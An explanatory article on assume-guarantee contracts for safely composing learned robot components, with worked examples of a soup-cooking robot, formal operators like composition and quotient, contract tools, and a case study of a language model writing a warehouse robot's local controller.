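# Assume-guarantee contracts for composing learned robot components

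## What a contract is and why robots with learned parts need one

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one part of a larger system. It pairs an assumption, which is what the part needs from its surroundings, with a guarantee, which is what the part delivers when the assumption holds. Software engineers used such pairs in the 1980s, and in the 2000s researchers applied them to cars and aircraft, where one company has to fit together parts from many suppliers. The same problem is now harder in robots, because many of their parts are trained on data and come with no specification.

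Suppose a kitchen robot has to heat a pot of soup and bring it to the table. It has a language planner (a language model that turns an instruction into a sequence of skill calls), skills (learned policies that each carry out one short task, here grasping, placing and switching a burner) and a camera module that estimates where objects are. The planner writes four calls: switch the burner on, wait five minutes, take the pot off the heat, and put it on the table. "Take the pot off the heat" is the skill library's description of the grasp skill. The plan needs this call both to get the pot into the gripper and to end the cooking, but the skill only does the first. Its training demonstrations stopped when the pot cleared the stove, so the skill stops there too, leaving the burner on.

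A robot brings hot soup to the table but leaves the burner on, even though each of its parts does its own work properly. The camera module locates the handle to within a centimetre, the burner lights, and the robot lifts the pot without spilling.

Tests of language planners have repeatedly found this outcome. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated home that completes the task "cook some food" and leaves the stove on. They needed separate safety rules for the actions along the way and for the state at the end, because a plan can pass every check on its actions and still leave the kitchen dangerous. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, had six language models write plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen that checked each action as it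 happened and the state of the room afterwards. Depending on the model, between 29 and 56 of the 100 plans contained a latent failure, one that blocks no action and gives no signal when it occurs. The most common cause was germs spreading from raw food. Another was appliances left on, as when GPT-5.4 forgot the stove in a plan for bacon and egg. When GPT-5.4 could see the new state after every step, its blocked actions fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98.

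The models can recognise that a lit burner is dangerous. In *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3-pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions when it judged them one at a time. But at best, 78% of its whole household plans were both successful and safe, and hazards left behind after the task accounted for 62% of its unsafe runs. For the other models, most hazards came up during the task. In these simulators a skill does exactly what its definition lists, so the planner has just left out a step. On a real robot there is also the soup case, in which the planner has a reason to leave the step out.

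A rule to always switch burners off would not be enough. *HomeLoop* (2026) simulates a home where a fire and a resident cooking both begin with the same alarm. GPT-6 Astra turned off the stove in both cases within 0.6 seconds, before it had taken a picture, and identified the cook about 15 seconds later. Yet when the resident left the house, which sets off no alarm, none of the models locked the house. Whether an action is right depends on a condition that someone has to write down.

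### Behaviours, assumptions and guarantees

A component is any part of the robot system with inputs and outputs, such as the planner, a skill, the camera module, or the drive behind a joint. Its environment is everything outside it that affects it, including the robot's other components. For example, the grasp skill's environment includes the camera module, the pot, and a child who might move the pot.

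A behaviour is one complete record of a run, with the value of every variable in the system at every moment from start to finish. Any condition on runs picks out a set of behaviours, namely those in which the condition is true. Both halves of a contract are conditions of this kind, so a contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. A component M is a set as well: all the behaviours that can occur with that component in place. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define what it takes for M to satisfy, or implement, the contract:

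M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, every behaviour that M can show and that meets the assumption must also meet the guarantee.

As a simplified example, suppose the record of a run contains only two yes-or-no facts, whether the camera module's estimate of the handle was accurate and whether the pot ended up in the gripper. There are then four possible behaviours. The assumption A contains the two with an accurate estimate, and the guarantee G contains the two with the pot in the gripper. The rule forbids only the behaviour in which the estimate is accurate but the pot does not end up in the gripper. A skill that lifts the pot whenever the estimate is accurate and knocks it over whenever the estimate is inaccurate therefore implements the contract, because the contract requires nothing of a component when its assumption is false.

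Because of this leniency, the grasp skill is responsible for the lift, and responsibility for the estimate must lie elsewhere. It also means that adding every behaviour outside A to G does not change which components implement the contract. A contract with this larger guarantee, G ∪ ¬A, is called saturated, and most of the theory uses it as the standard form because it simplifies the formulas for combining contracts.

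Taken literally, the rule lets a component satisfy its contract by violating the assumption itself. Suppose the grasp skill jogs the camera every time before it reaches for the pot. All its behaviours then fall outside A, so M ∩ A is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. Benveniste and colleagues prevent this by separating the variables a component controls from those it does not, and by requiring an implementation to accept any history of the variables it does not control. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a software tool for computing with contracts, restricts assumptions to the component's inputs.

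On a robot, one component's outputs soon affect another's inputs. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) uses a simulated warehouse robot whose perception component is guaranteed to locate people to within a stated error only on the assumption that the robot turns slowly. A different component, the local controller, sets the turning speed. The controller can meet its own written requirements and still turn the robot too fast, so that perception's guarantee no longer holds when a worker steps into the path. Unit tests miss this because they usually replace the perception component with an ideal stand-in that has no such assumption.

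A behaviour is a whole run, so if the camera estimate goes bad at second 50, the entire run lies outside A. A grasp skill that dropped the pot at second 10 then has not violated its contract, which makes checking whole runs a poor way to find out what broke. When assigning blame, Damera and colleagues therefore count a failure against a component if its assumption had held up to that moment, whatever happened later.

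### Two operators for time

Conditions on whole runs have to refer to time, and two operators express most of what a robot contract needs. "Always h" is true of a run if h holds at every moment of it. "Eventually within T seconds q" is true if q holds at some moment before T seconds are up. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on changing quantities such as distance or speed, writes them □h and ◇[0,T] q. Each can be defined from the other using "not", since h always holds exactly when it is false that h eventually fails. A violation of "always" can be detected at the first moment h fails, but a violation of "eventually" can be detected only once the time has run out. Without a deadline, it can never be detected, because q could still become true later.

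With these operators the soup robot's contracts fit in a small table. The numbers are invented.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera module | always: pot in view, arm slower than 0.5 m/s | always: estimated handle position within 1 cm of the true one |
| Switch skill | gripper empty at the start | eventually within 5 s: burner in the requested state |
| Grasp skill | gripper empty at the start; always: handle estimate within 1 cm | eventually within 10 s: pot in the gripper; always: pot tilt under 10° |
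| Place skill | pot in the gripper at the start; clear space on the table | eventually within 15 s: pot standing on the table |
| Language planner | each skill delivers what its library entry lists; burner off once the grasp ends | eventually within 10 min: hot soup on the table and burner off |

In the failed run, the first four rows all hold. The planner's assumption is false, so its guarantee is not required, and every component has satisfied its contract while the kitchen is at risk. The table makes the mismatch visible, because the planner assumes "burner off" and nothing in the grasp row guarantees it. A person or a program can find this before the robot touches the stove, and the rules for combining contracts make the search mechanical. The repair is an extra call to the switch skill, or a new grasp skill with a wider guarantee. Another kind of gap remains, since the grasp row lists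 what the skill brings about but not what else it might disturb on the way, such as the knob of the next burner.

### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary of contracts comes from programming. In the mid-1980s Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the Eiffel language, proposed that every routine have a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the routine must then satisfy. His *Design by contract* gives the example of a builder who agrees to put up at least three storeys for at most a million francs on a parcel of at least one hectare that the client has to find. The builder has no obligation if the client finds no such parcel, but otherwise the client can refuse a building that is too low or too expensive. Under Meyer's rule for replacing a routine, the new version may require less and guarantee more, but never the reverse. Contracts for skills that run in sequence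 still mostly take his form, with a precondition at the start and an effect at the end.

Unlike a routine, which runs and returns, a brake controller never returns, and its continuous interaction with its surroundings matters most. Interface automata, which Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2001, partly describe this kind of interaction. An interface automaton records the order in which others may call a component and the order in which the component calls others. Two components are compatible if they can work together in at least one environment.

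Benveniste and colleagues then allowed contracts to include any condition on runs, including timing, faults and continuous physical quantities. They were working for SPEEDS, a European research project, on an industrial problem. Since the 1980s, car and aircraft makers had bought entire subsystems from suppliers and found errors only when they put everything together, which caused delay and expense. A contract made clear which firm was responsible for what. Many versions of the theory followed, and the monograph *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) brought them together.

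*Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an inspection rover with three components in a chain. A detection module finds obstacles, a planner proposes routes around them, and an agent picks the shortest route. Each has a contract of the form "if the assumption holds for the input, the guarantee eventually holds for the output", and each guarantee implies the next component's assumption. Together, the contracts imply that valid camera input eventually yields the shortest clear path. Cardoso and colleagues proved the planner's and the agent's contracts with formal tools. They allowed only testing for the detection module, reasoning that it may contain a learned component, which cannot be formally verified. The conclusion about the rover is therefore only as reliable as the testing of that module.

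### What changes when the parts are learned

The supplier of a brake controller can state its voltage range because an engineer designed it for that range. The grasp skill has no designed range of pots. It works on whatever its training happened to prepare it for, and the only way to learn its limits is to test it. Common sense is a weak guide to what can go wrong. Huang and colleagues collected hazards by watching agents at work, after finding that people had not thought to list some of the agents' mistakes. For example, agents left the refrigerator open after taking out the food, which a person would know to close without being told.

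Language models raise a related problem. As Damera and colleagues point out, human engineers learn the unwritten conditions of a particular system in design reviews, but a model's training doesn't cover them, so any condition the prompt omits is missing from what the model builds.

One remedy is to have the skill output its own conditions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) trains skills that output, with each proposed motion, the yes-or-no statements about the world that should become true as the motion unfolds. An ordinary planning program can use these statements to order skills, check effects and replan. However, the statements are predictions from the same network that moves the arm, so a grasp skill can output "burner off" without anything having checked the burner.

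The other problem is probability. Under the rule M ∩ A ⊆ G, a skill that succeeds 97 times in 100 does not implement the contract, because even one possible behaviour that drops the pot breaks the rule. Trials alone cannot show that a skill meets this strict standard. Damera and colleagues show that if N independent trials all succeed, the chance of failure is at most 1 − β^(1/N) with confidence 1 − β. After 30 successful lifts in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, and getting the bound below 1% takes 299. These bounds apply only to pots and kitchens drawn from the same distribution as the trials. The contract's assumption must therefore include that this kitchen is like the ones in the tests, which is hard to check from inside the kitchen.

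## Combining contracts: refinement, composition and quotient

The soup robot's contracts fit in five rows, and a reader can find the gap between them by eye. A real robot has far more contracts, so a program has to search for gaps using operations from contract theory. Refinement checks whether one contract can replace another. Composition combines the parts' contracts into a contract for the whole, and the quotient gives the contract for a part that nobody has built yet.

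### Saturation and refinement

These operations compare sets of behaviours, which causes trouble when two engineers write the same obligation in different ways. For example, one engineer's contract for a camera module might assume that the camera moves at 0.2 m/s or slower and guarantee a position error of at most 10 mm, while another's repeats the speed limit in the guarantee. The two guarantees are different sets, yet the same components implement both contracts. Saturation replaces the guarantee G with G ∪ ¬A, where A is the assumption. This adds every run in which the camera exceeds 0.2 m/s to both guarantees, making them equal. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) used the proof checker Coq to prove that saturation never changes which components satisfy a contract.

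With saturated guarantees, the contract (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′

Refinement extends Meyer's rule for replacing a routine to whole runs. The replacement must accept every environment the original accepts and guarantee at least as much. A camera module rated for 0.5 m/s and 5 mm refines the one above and can take its place without new analysis. A module rated for 0.1 m/s and 2 mm does not refine it, however accurate it is, because a robot designed around the old module may move the camera at 0.2 m/s.

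Refinement also lets separate teams work at the same time. If the teams' contracts combine into one that refines the system's contract, and each part implements its own contract, the finished parts will work together.

### Composition

Now add a grasp skill that assumes a position error of at most 15 mm and guarantees that it lifts the pot. For the moment, a separate arm controller decides how fast the camera moves. With saturated guarantees, the composition of two contracts is

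(A₁, G₁) ∥ (A₂, G₂) = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

The second half means that the system meets both guarantees. The first half, the system's assumption, is not simply A₁ ∩ A₂ (a slow camera and an error of at most 15 mm), because that would require the outside world to limit the error. The camera module is meant to do this, and it already keeps the error to 10 mm.

The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) removes that requirement. It adds to the assumption every run that the two components never produce as long as they meet their contracts. A run with a slow camera and a 40 mm error is one of these. Admitting it costs nothing, because it cannot happen, and once the assumption admits all such runs, the condition on the error drops out. What remains is a camera speed of at most 0.2 m/s. (The formula also admits some fast runs in which the skill has a good estimate and still fails to lift the pot, but a working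 skill never produces those either.)

The system's assumption is weaker than the two separate assumptions combined, because one part's guarantee supplies what the other part needs. Kastenbaum and colleagues define the composition as the strictest contract that meets two conditions. Every pair of implementations must satisfy it, and any environment it accepts, when joined with one of the parts, must be a valid environment for the other.

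### When each part depends on the other

On many robots the camera sits on the wrist, so the skill that reaches for the pot also moves the camera. Suppose the grasp skill now guarantees that, when the error is at most 15 mm, it lifts the pot and never moves the camera faster than 0.15 m/s. The camera module guarantees an error of at most 10 mm when the camera moves at 0.2 m/s or less. Each guarantee is strong enough to meet the other's assumption, but the contracts still allow a run in which the error exceeds 15 mm and the camera moves faster than 0.2 m/s, because neither guarantee applies in that run.

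| Top camera speed and largest error | Camera contract | Skill contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 m/s, 8 mm, pot lifted | holds | holds |
| 0.12 m/s, 40 mm | fails | holds, since its assumption is false |
| 0.3 m/s, 8 mm | holds, since its assumption is false | fails |
| 0.3 m/s, 40 mm | holds, since its assumption is false | holds, since its assumption is false |

In the last row the arm moves too fast, so the images blur and the camera module's contract no longer requires an accurate estimate. The estimate is off by 40 mm, so the skill's contract no longer requires the arm to stay under its speed limit. Because each component's failure violates the other's assumption, the robot can knock the pot over without either component breaking its contract.

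This problem shows up in the composition formula. Two kinds of run satisfy both saturated guarantees. In the first, the speed is at most 0.15 m/s, the error is at most 10 mm and the pot is lifted. In the second, the speed is above 0.2 m/s and the error is above 15 mm. The composite's assumption excludes only the second kind, so the system guarantees the lift provided the robot does not move too fast with a bad estimate. The contract is correct but useless, because nothing outside the system controls the speed, which the skill sets, or the error, which the camera module sets.

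One repair is to make the speed limit unconditional. The skill's new contract has no assumption at all. It guarantees a speed of at most 0.15 m/s in every run, and a lifted pot in every run where the error stays within 15 mm. Now the camera module's assumption always holds, so the error stays within 10 mm, so the skill lifts the pot. Only the first kind of run satisfies both guarantees. For the assumption, the formula gives

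(speed ≤ 0.2 m/s) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

and this covers every possible run, since any run above 0.2 m/s lies outside G₁ ∩ G₂. The composite requires nothing of the outside. The price is that the skill must respect the limit even when its estimate is completely wrong, which is hard to establish for a learned policy. A speed limiter in the arm's drive can do it instead, as a component of its own whose contract has no assumption.

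### Induction over time

The other repair keeps the skill's condition and changes what counts as satisfying a contract. Under the rule for whole runs, a bad estimate at any time releases the skill from its speed limit for the entire run. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, instead check satisfaction as time passes. In their weak version, the guarantee must hold at least as long as the assumption does. They prove this is enough for a chain, where one component feeds the next, but not for a loop. In a loop, speed and error could both jump out of bounds at the same instant, and again neither component would have failed first. Loops need strong satisfaction, where the guarantee must hold slightly longer than the assumption does.

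A delay of one control cycle is enough here. Suppose the skill chooses the speed for each cycle from the estimates of earlier cycles. In cycle 0 the arm is at rest, so the error is at most 10 mm. The skill has received only good estimates, so in cycle 1 it moves at 0.15 m/s or slower. The camera has stayed under 0.2 m/s, so the error in cycle 1 is again at most 10 mm. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle. A run that reaches 0.3 m/s and 40 mm must therefore have a first cycle in which the speed or the error exceeds its limit. If the speed is too high in that cycle, the skill broke its contract, because all the earlier estimates were good. If only the error is too large, the camera module broke its contract. This agrees with the rule that Damera and colleagues use to assign blame.

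Control theory papers make the same argument in continuous time. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) notes that the system's property does not follow directly from the local contracts, because the implications may be circular. The proof in *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) moves forward in intervals of fixed length, because infinitely many shrinking intervals could add up to only a few seconds.

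A condition like this is an inductive invariant. It must hold at the start, and every step from a state where it holds must lead to another such state. In the example, the invariant is "speed at most 0.15 m/s and error at most 10 mm". Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, look for a smaller invariant for each component under its own contract and join them into one for the whole system. With some manual help, this worked on a database protocol from MongoDB that no existing automatic method could handle.

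Induction requires the conditions to hold at the start, so it fails if the previous skill hands over the arm still moving at 0.3 m/s. It also proves only "always" conditions. Suppose the camera module guarantees that it eventually finds the pot if the arm eventually moves aside, and the skill guarantees that it eventually moves the arm aside if the camera eventually finds the pot. Both can then wait forever without breaking their contracts. The lift in the example is also an "eventually" guarantee, but it is safe because induction first shows that the error stays small for the whole run, and the lift then follows from the skill's contract alone.

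### The quotient

Composition needs a contract for every part. Often one part is missing, and the question is what it would have to do. Given the system's contract (A, G) and the contract of the existing part (A₁, G₁), the quotient is

(A ∩ G₁, (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁))

The missing part may assume everything the system may assume, plus what the existing part guarantees. It must deliver the system's guarantee and meet the existing part's assumption. A part completes the system exactly when its contract refines this one.

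Suppose the robot has the camera module but no grasp skill, and the system must lift the pot without any assumptions. The quotient is a contract for the missing skill. It lets the skill assume an error of at most 10 mm as long as the camera stays within 0.2 m/s, and requires the skill to lift the pot and keep the camera within that speed. The run at 0.3 m/s with a 40 mm error violates this contract, because an error that follows from the skill's own speeding no longer exempts the skill from its guarantee. The skill with the unconditional speed limit refines the quotient, but the original skill does not. Computing the quotient gives this repair even if nobody has noticed the loop, so engineers also use it to specify components that a language model will write.

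The formula always returns a contract, even when no component could meet it.

### Contracts that no component can meet

A contract is compatible if its assumption is not empty, so that some environment suits it, and a saturated contract is consistent if its guarantee is not empty. These two tests catch only the worst cases. The looped camera and skill pass both, since their composite has a large assumption and a non-empty guarantee.

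A consistent contract can still be impossible to build. Suppose a contract requires a gripper to let go of the pot exactly one second before someone bumps the table. Some runs satisfy this, but no gripper can know in advance when the bump will come. A contract is realizable if some component can respond to every input the assumption A allows, as it arrives, and keep doing so forever without breaking the guarantee G. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) explains that in linear temporal logic, which has "always" and "eventually" but no clock times, a contract is realizable exactly when the formula "A implies G" is realizable.

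Unrealizable contracts are easy to write. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a graduate class in which six teams specified the software of a microwave oven and proved three safety requirements from their component contracts. All six teams' proofs succeeded, but only one team had specified components that could be built. Another team required the remaining time to fall while the oven was cooking, and to stay constant while the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. These requirements conflict when the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled and nobody presses a button. The tool's consistency check missed the conflict because it only tests whether the guarantees can all hold in some environment. Gacek and colleagues also found unrealizable requirements in two of their large industrial models, and they note that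 engineers can end up writing such requirements because they want to complete a proof.

Their algorithm looks a fixed number of steps ahead. It checks whether a component can answer every valid input for that many steps, and whether every valid history of that length allows one more answer. If both checks pass, the contract is realizable. If the first fails, it is not. If only the second fails, the algorithm looks further ahead, and on some contracts it never stops. One such contract requires a counter to drop by one at every step and never go below zero. A high enough starting value can meet this requirement for any given number of steps, but no starting value can meet it forever. A faster version of the algorithm sometimes rejects a realizable contract, though this never happened in their case studies.

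### Missions built from contracts

A program can sometimes construct a component automatically from a realizable contract, but the computation required grows very steeply with the length of the formula. Early work on robot missions used contracts to keep the formulas short. *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that patrols two regions by day and two others by night, greets everyone it meets, and by day also registers them. When the mission was written as one formula, turning it into a controller took 35.6 seconds, and the controller had 119 states. The paper's tool, CROME, composes the goals that apply at the same time and builds separate controllers for day and night. Building these two controllers took 0.14 seconds, and they had 5 and 3 states. The total was 1.60 seconds, including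 the preparation and the controllers that move the robot from one patrol to the other. The comparison covers a single small example, and the method requires that day and night never overlap and that each last longer than the changeover.

*Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues, 2022) presents CR³, a related tool for missions that a library of existing controllers cannot carry out. CR³ can use the quotient to describe the missing controller and search other libraries for it, or it can change the mission as little as possible until the library suffices. In one example, the mission required the robot to greet a person in the same time step it detected them, but the library's controller greeted one step later. CR³ rewrote the mission to allow the delay. This is harmless for a greeting, but an engineer should check the rewritten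 mission if it involves an emergency stop.

### What the tools compute

Computing compositions and quotients by formula soon gives unreadable contracts. Even the exact composition of one camera module and one skill included terms for runs that neither part would ever produce, and internal quantities such as the position error accumulate with each added part. Pacti, a tool by Incer and colleagues, avoids this by computing safe approximations instead of exact results. Composition is the strictest contract that is true of the system, so any looser contract is also true of it. The quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing part, so any stricter one still completes the system. Pacti therefore loosens compositions and tightens quotients to remove every variable that is invisible from outside.

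Pacti composes contracts made of linear inequalities using linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method. In one of the Pacti paper's examples, a buffer that accepts an input of at most 2 feeds a second buffer that accepts at most 1. Neither buffer's output exceeds its input. Pacti applies the second buffer's stricter limit to the pair, so the combined contract accepts an input of at most 1 and guarantees that the output never exceeds that input. The combined contract does not mention the signal between the buffers. Pacti does not compose two components when each one's assumption depends on the other's output, so it would reject the original camera and skill.

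Linear inequalities cannot express "always" or "eventually". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, October 2026) extended Pacti to GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) contract can specify what holds at the start, what always holds, and what keeps recurring. The paper's example is a car's emergency brake, with a supervisor that commands a speed, a vehicle that follows the command, and a module that predicts the remaining distance to an obstacle. Composing the supervisor and vehicle contracts in Pacti produced a condition that neither contained, which is that the obstacle must be at least 20 m away whenever there is no warning. This condition is needed because between 15 m and 20 m the supervisor could command a speed below 2 m/s, which the vehicle does not accept in its moving mode.

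| Calculation | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake, composition and quotient | 3 components | 0.93 s |
| Chain of components | 8 components | 2.8 s |
| Removing yes-or-no variables | 2 variables | 0.06 s |
| | 6 variables | 27 s |
| | 8 variables | over the 600 s limit |
| Removing real-valued variables | 8 variables | under 0.8 s |

Margins add up along the chain. Each component accepts values from 0 to 100 and may shift its signal by 0.5, so a chain of eight accepts only inputs from 3.5 to 96.5.

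The results are safe but often stricter than necessary. Narter and colleagues ran 16,000 checks on small random formulas and found no wrong result. The step that computes what the system needs from outside gave the exact answer in 69% of cases, but in only 35% of the nontrivial ones. Most of the misses came from random formulas that no component could satisfy on some inputs, and without those the figure was 90%. On 15 other problems, their method never matched the exact answer from an automata-based method. The automata-based method was faster when there were many variables to remove (7.8 seconds against 137 for seven), but it slowed sharply with each added condition that must keep recurring. It took 62 seconds for five of these conditions and ran out of time at six, while the new method handled eight in 0.36 seconds.

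Deadlines are a harder problem for robots. GR(1) has no direct way to write "eventually within 10 seconds", so the formula has to count time steps. At ten steps a second, it has to cover a hundred steps, and the longest window in these tests covered eight. An engineer can add a timer variable instead, but then the contract has to specify how the timer behaves, and the tool has one more variable to remove.

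## Deriving the contract for a component that a language model writes

Damera and colleagues at the University of Maryland developed C-BASE, a design method based on the quotient, and used it to specify a component for a language model to write. In their example, the simulated warehouse robot's perception, localization and drive stayed fixed, and the language model had to write the local controller, which turns a planned route into speed and turning commands 20 times a second.

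The robot must drive 12 m across open floor and stop at a dock within 90 seconds, at most 0.10 m and 0.15 rad (about 9 degrees) off target. It must never exceed 0.5 m/s. A worker walks across the route, and until the robot has docked, it must keep at least 0.40 m between its body and the worker's.

### What the task description leaves out

An engineer could give that last paragraph to a programmer as a task description. It covers the whole mission but doesn't limit how fast the robot may turn, and all three fixed components need that limit.

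| Component | Assumes about turning | Guarantees in return |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | at most 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view | reports at most 0.40 s old, overstating the clearance by at most 0.30 m |
| Localization | at most 1.0 rad/s in the 2 s before every stop | at rest, position within 0.05 m and heading within 0.03 rad |
| Drive | at most 1.0 rad/s at all times | the robot travels at most 0.02 m further than its commands imply |

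The reasons lie inside the neighbouring components. Perception finds the worker in a camera image and reads the distance from a separate laser scan, so turning between the two recordings misaligns them. Localization's heading estimate gets worse when the robot stops after a fast turn, and the drive has a maximum turning rate. Someone who knows only the mission cannot work any of this out. Even Damera and colleagues, who wrote the contracts, hand-wrote a controller whose first version turned at 1.9 rad/s.

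*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether language models meet requirements that a prompt omits, using 60 requirements across three tasks. The models often did, but inconsistently, and this behavior was more likely to disappear after a model update. Putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance, so it helps to know which ones matter. A limit of 0.8 rad/s, which depends on the timing of one robot's sensors, is also much harder to infer than a general good practice.

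### From the quotient to a requirement the controller can follow

The quotient recovers the three limits mechanically because it requires the missing component to meet the existing components' assumptions. Damera and colleagues call these limits preservation obligations. They constrain only the controller's commands, so a test program can check them without running any other component.

As with the camera module and the grasp skill, if a controller spins, gets a bad report because of the spin, and then drives into the worker, it has broken its contract.

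The quotient is still not a usable brief, because its clearance condition refers to the true distance between robot and worker. The controller receives only a reported distance, which may be 0.40 s old and 0.30 m too large. C-BASE therefore replaces the condition with a stricter one on the reported distance. At full speed, with the oldest permitted report and 0.05 s until the next command, the terms add up as follows.

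| Term | Distance |
|---|---|
| Clearance that the mission requires | 0.40 m |
| Largest error in the reported clearance | 0.30 m |
| Tolerances for the movement of robot and worker | 0.04 m |
| Robot's travel in 0.45 s at 0.5 m/s | 0.225 m |
| Worker's approach in 0.45 s at 1.5 m/s | 0.675 m |
| Reported clearance needed | 1.64 m |

The 1.5 m/s covers swinging arms and legs as well as walking; the fastest limb in the measurements approached at 1.385 m/s. For a robot that is already standing still, the sum only drops to about 1.4 m, since the worker may keep coming. A controller has to stop well back from the worker's path and wait, because driving up to the path and braking at the last moment would not meet this requirement. The docking condition tightens in the same way, requiring the robot to be within 0.05 m and 0.12 rad of the dock by its own estimate, which leaves room for localization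 error.

The tightened version is the derived requirement that the language model receives. Because it refines the quotient, any controller that meets it completes the system. Damera and colleagues proved the distance inequality by hand, and their program checked the refinement on sampled cases and on short runs built from the worst case. The check failed whenever they dropped a term from the margin, the turning limits or the speed rule. The same program writes the model's brief and the tests that score its controller, so both use the same formulas.

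A person still had to devise the tightening. Narter and colleagues automate this step for simpler contracts. In their emergency-brake example, the system's contract limits the car's speed, but the missing supervisor sets only the commanded speed, which the vehicle follows to within 0.5 m/s. Their tool removed the actual speed from the quotient and returned a limit on the command. At 5 m from an obstacle, the command may be at most 3.5 m/s, which preserves a 1 m safety distance over a one-second step despite the tracking error. The tool also kept the vehicle's assumptions about the command. The warehouse robot would be much harder, because its 90-second deadline spans 1,800 control steps.

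There was also a risk that no controller could meet the quotient, because localization's limit covers the two seconds before every stop, and a controller cannot always know two seconds ahead that it will have to stop. Here, though, a controller that never turns faster than 0.8 rad/s meets all three limits without predicting anything. Damera and colleagues wrote such a reference controller themselves, and it met the whole derived requirement.

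### Why the mission alone is an unsound requirement

For comparison, they also wrote a contract that captures the usual task description. Under this mission-only requirement, the controller may assume ideal neighbours, whose reports are always exact and current, and only has to complete the mission using those reports.

Damera and colleagues prove that the mission-only requirement is unsound because every component can satisfy its own contract while the system fails. The proof needs only one run in which the robot fails its mission even though the outside world meets the system's assumption. In that run, at least one neighbour must be less than ideal, and a neighbour may break its guarantee only if its own assumption is false. The mission-only requirement covers only runs with ideal neighbours, so it allows the controller to do anything in this one. The neighbours' contracts also allow the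 run, so the robot can hit the worker without any component violating its contract.

Such a run can occur even when every neighbour stays within its tolerances, if the controller treats a report from 0.40 s ago as current. An engineer can prevent this by adding margins by hand, but margins do not help when the controller turns too fast, because the neighbour's error is then unbounded. The theorem still holds for runs of this kind if the requirement includes every tolerance that the neighbours advertise.

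Unit tests that replace the neighbours with ideal stand-ins, called mocks, cannot expose the fault, because the dangerous run occurs only when the neighbours are not ideal. Damera and colleagues show that an unsafe controller can behave exactly like a safe one in every run with ideal neighbours, in which case no such test can tell the two apart, whatever it checks and however long it runs. They call this unit-test blindness. One remedy is to set the mocks to the worst values that the contracts allow. Another is to check the turning limits directly, which catches any controller that exceeds them during the test.

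The problem matters more when language models write the tests as well as the code. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025. Of the commits in which coding agents changed tests, 36% added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. The study did not measure how many faults the mocks hid.

### What the language model delivered

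The model was a version of Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters. It worked from one of three briefs: the derived requirement, the mission-only requirement, or a task in plain language. Under each brief, it had six rounds to write a whole controller and then six to write a governor. A governor is a smaller program that adjusts the commands of an existing route follower, which has no rule for people. A test program ran every attempt through 482 simulated scenarios and returned the worst failure and the formula it violated. No attempt passed, so the model finally chose from a menu of 384 ready-made governors.

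The menu gives the clearest comparison between the requirements because a program can test every design on it. Of the 384 designs, 12 met the derived requirement, and all 12 fulfilled the mission in every scenario with the neighbours at the worst values their contracts allow. The mission-only requirement admitted 112 designs, 88 of which failed in at least one of these scenarios.

Under the derived requirement, the model chose one of the 12. Its first choice under the mission-only requirement was safe, but when Damera and colleagues repeated the selection 20 times with new random seeds, three of the choices were among the 88 unsafe designs. Random picks from the 112 would have been unsafe far more often, so the model's judgement helped somewhat. The researchers then tested the first unsafe choice, which had failed in only 8 of the 482 scenarios, in the full simulator, with the real perception,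 localization and drive in place of the mocks.

| Design | Ordinary episodes passed | Episodes passed at the edge of the contracts | Closest to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen under the derived requirement | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Chosen under the mission-only requirement, safe | 30 of 30 | not run | 1.57 m |
| Chosen under the mission-only requirement, unsafe | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
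| Chosen under the plain-language task | 30 of 30 | not run | 1.22 m |
| Reference, hand-written to the derived requirement | 30 of 30 | not run | 1.56 m |
| Control, hand-written to the mission-only requirement | 0 of 30 | not run | contact in 29 episodes |

All four of the model's choices passed all 30 ordinary episodes, although one of them was unsafe. Damera and colleagues then searched for conditions that would expose the fault without violating the neighbours' contracts. In the condition they found, localization had its largest permitted error while moving, the worker's reported position was pushed towards its error limit, and the worker crossed at 0.6 m/s. There the unsafe design broke the 0.40 m clearance in 6 of 22 episodes and came within 0.14 m of the worker. It reached the dock every time, so a test that checked only arrival would have recorded 22 successes.

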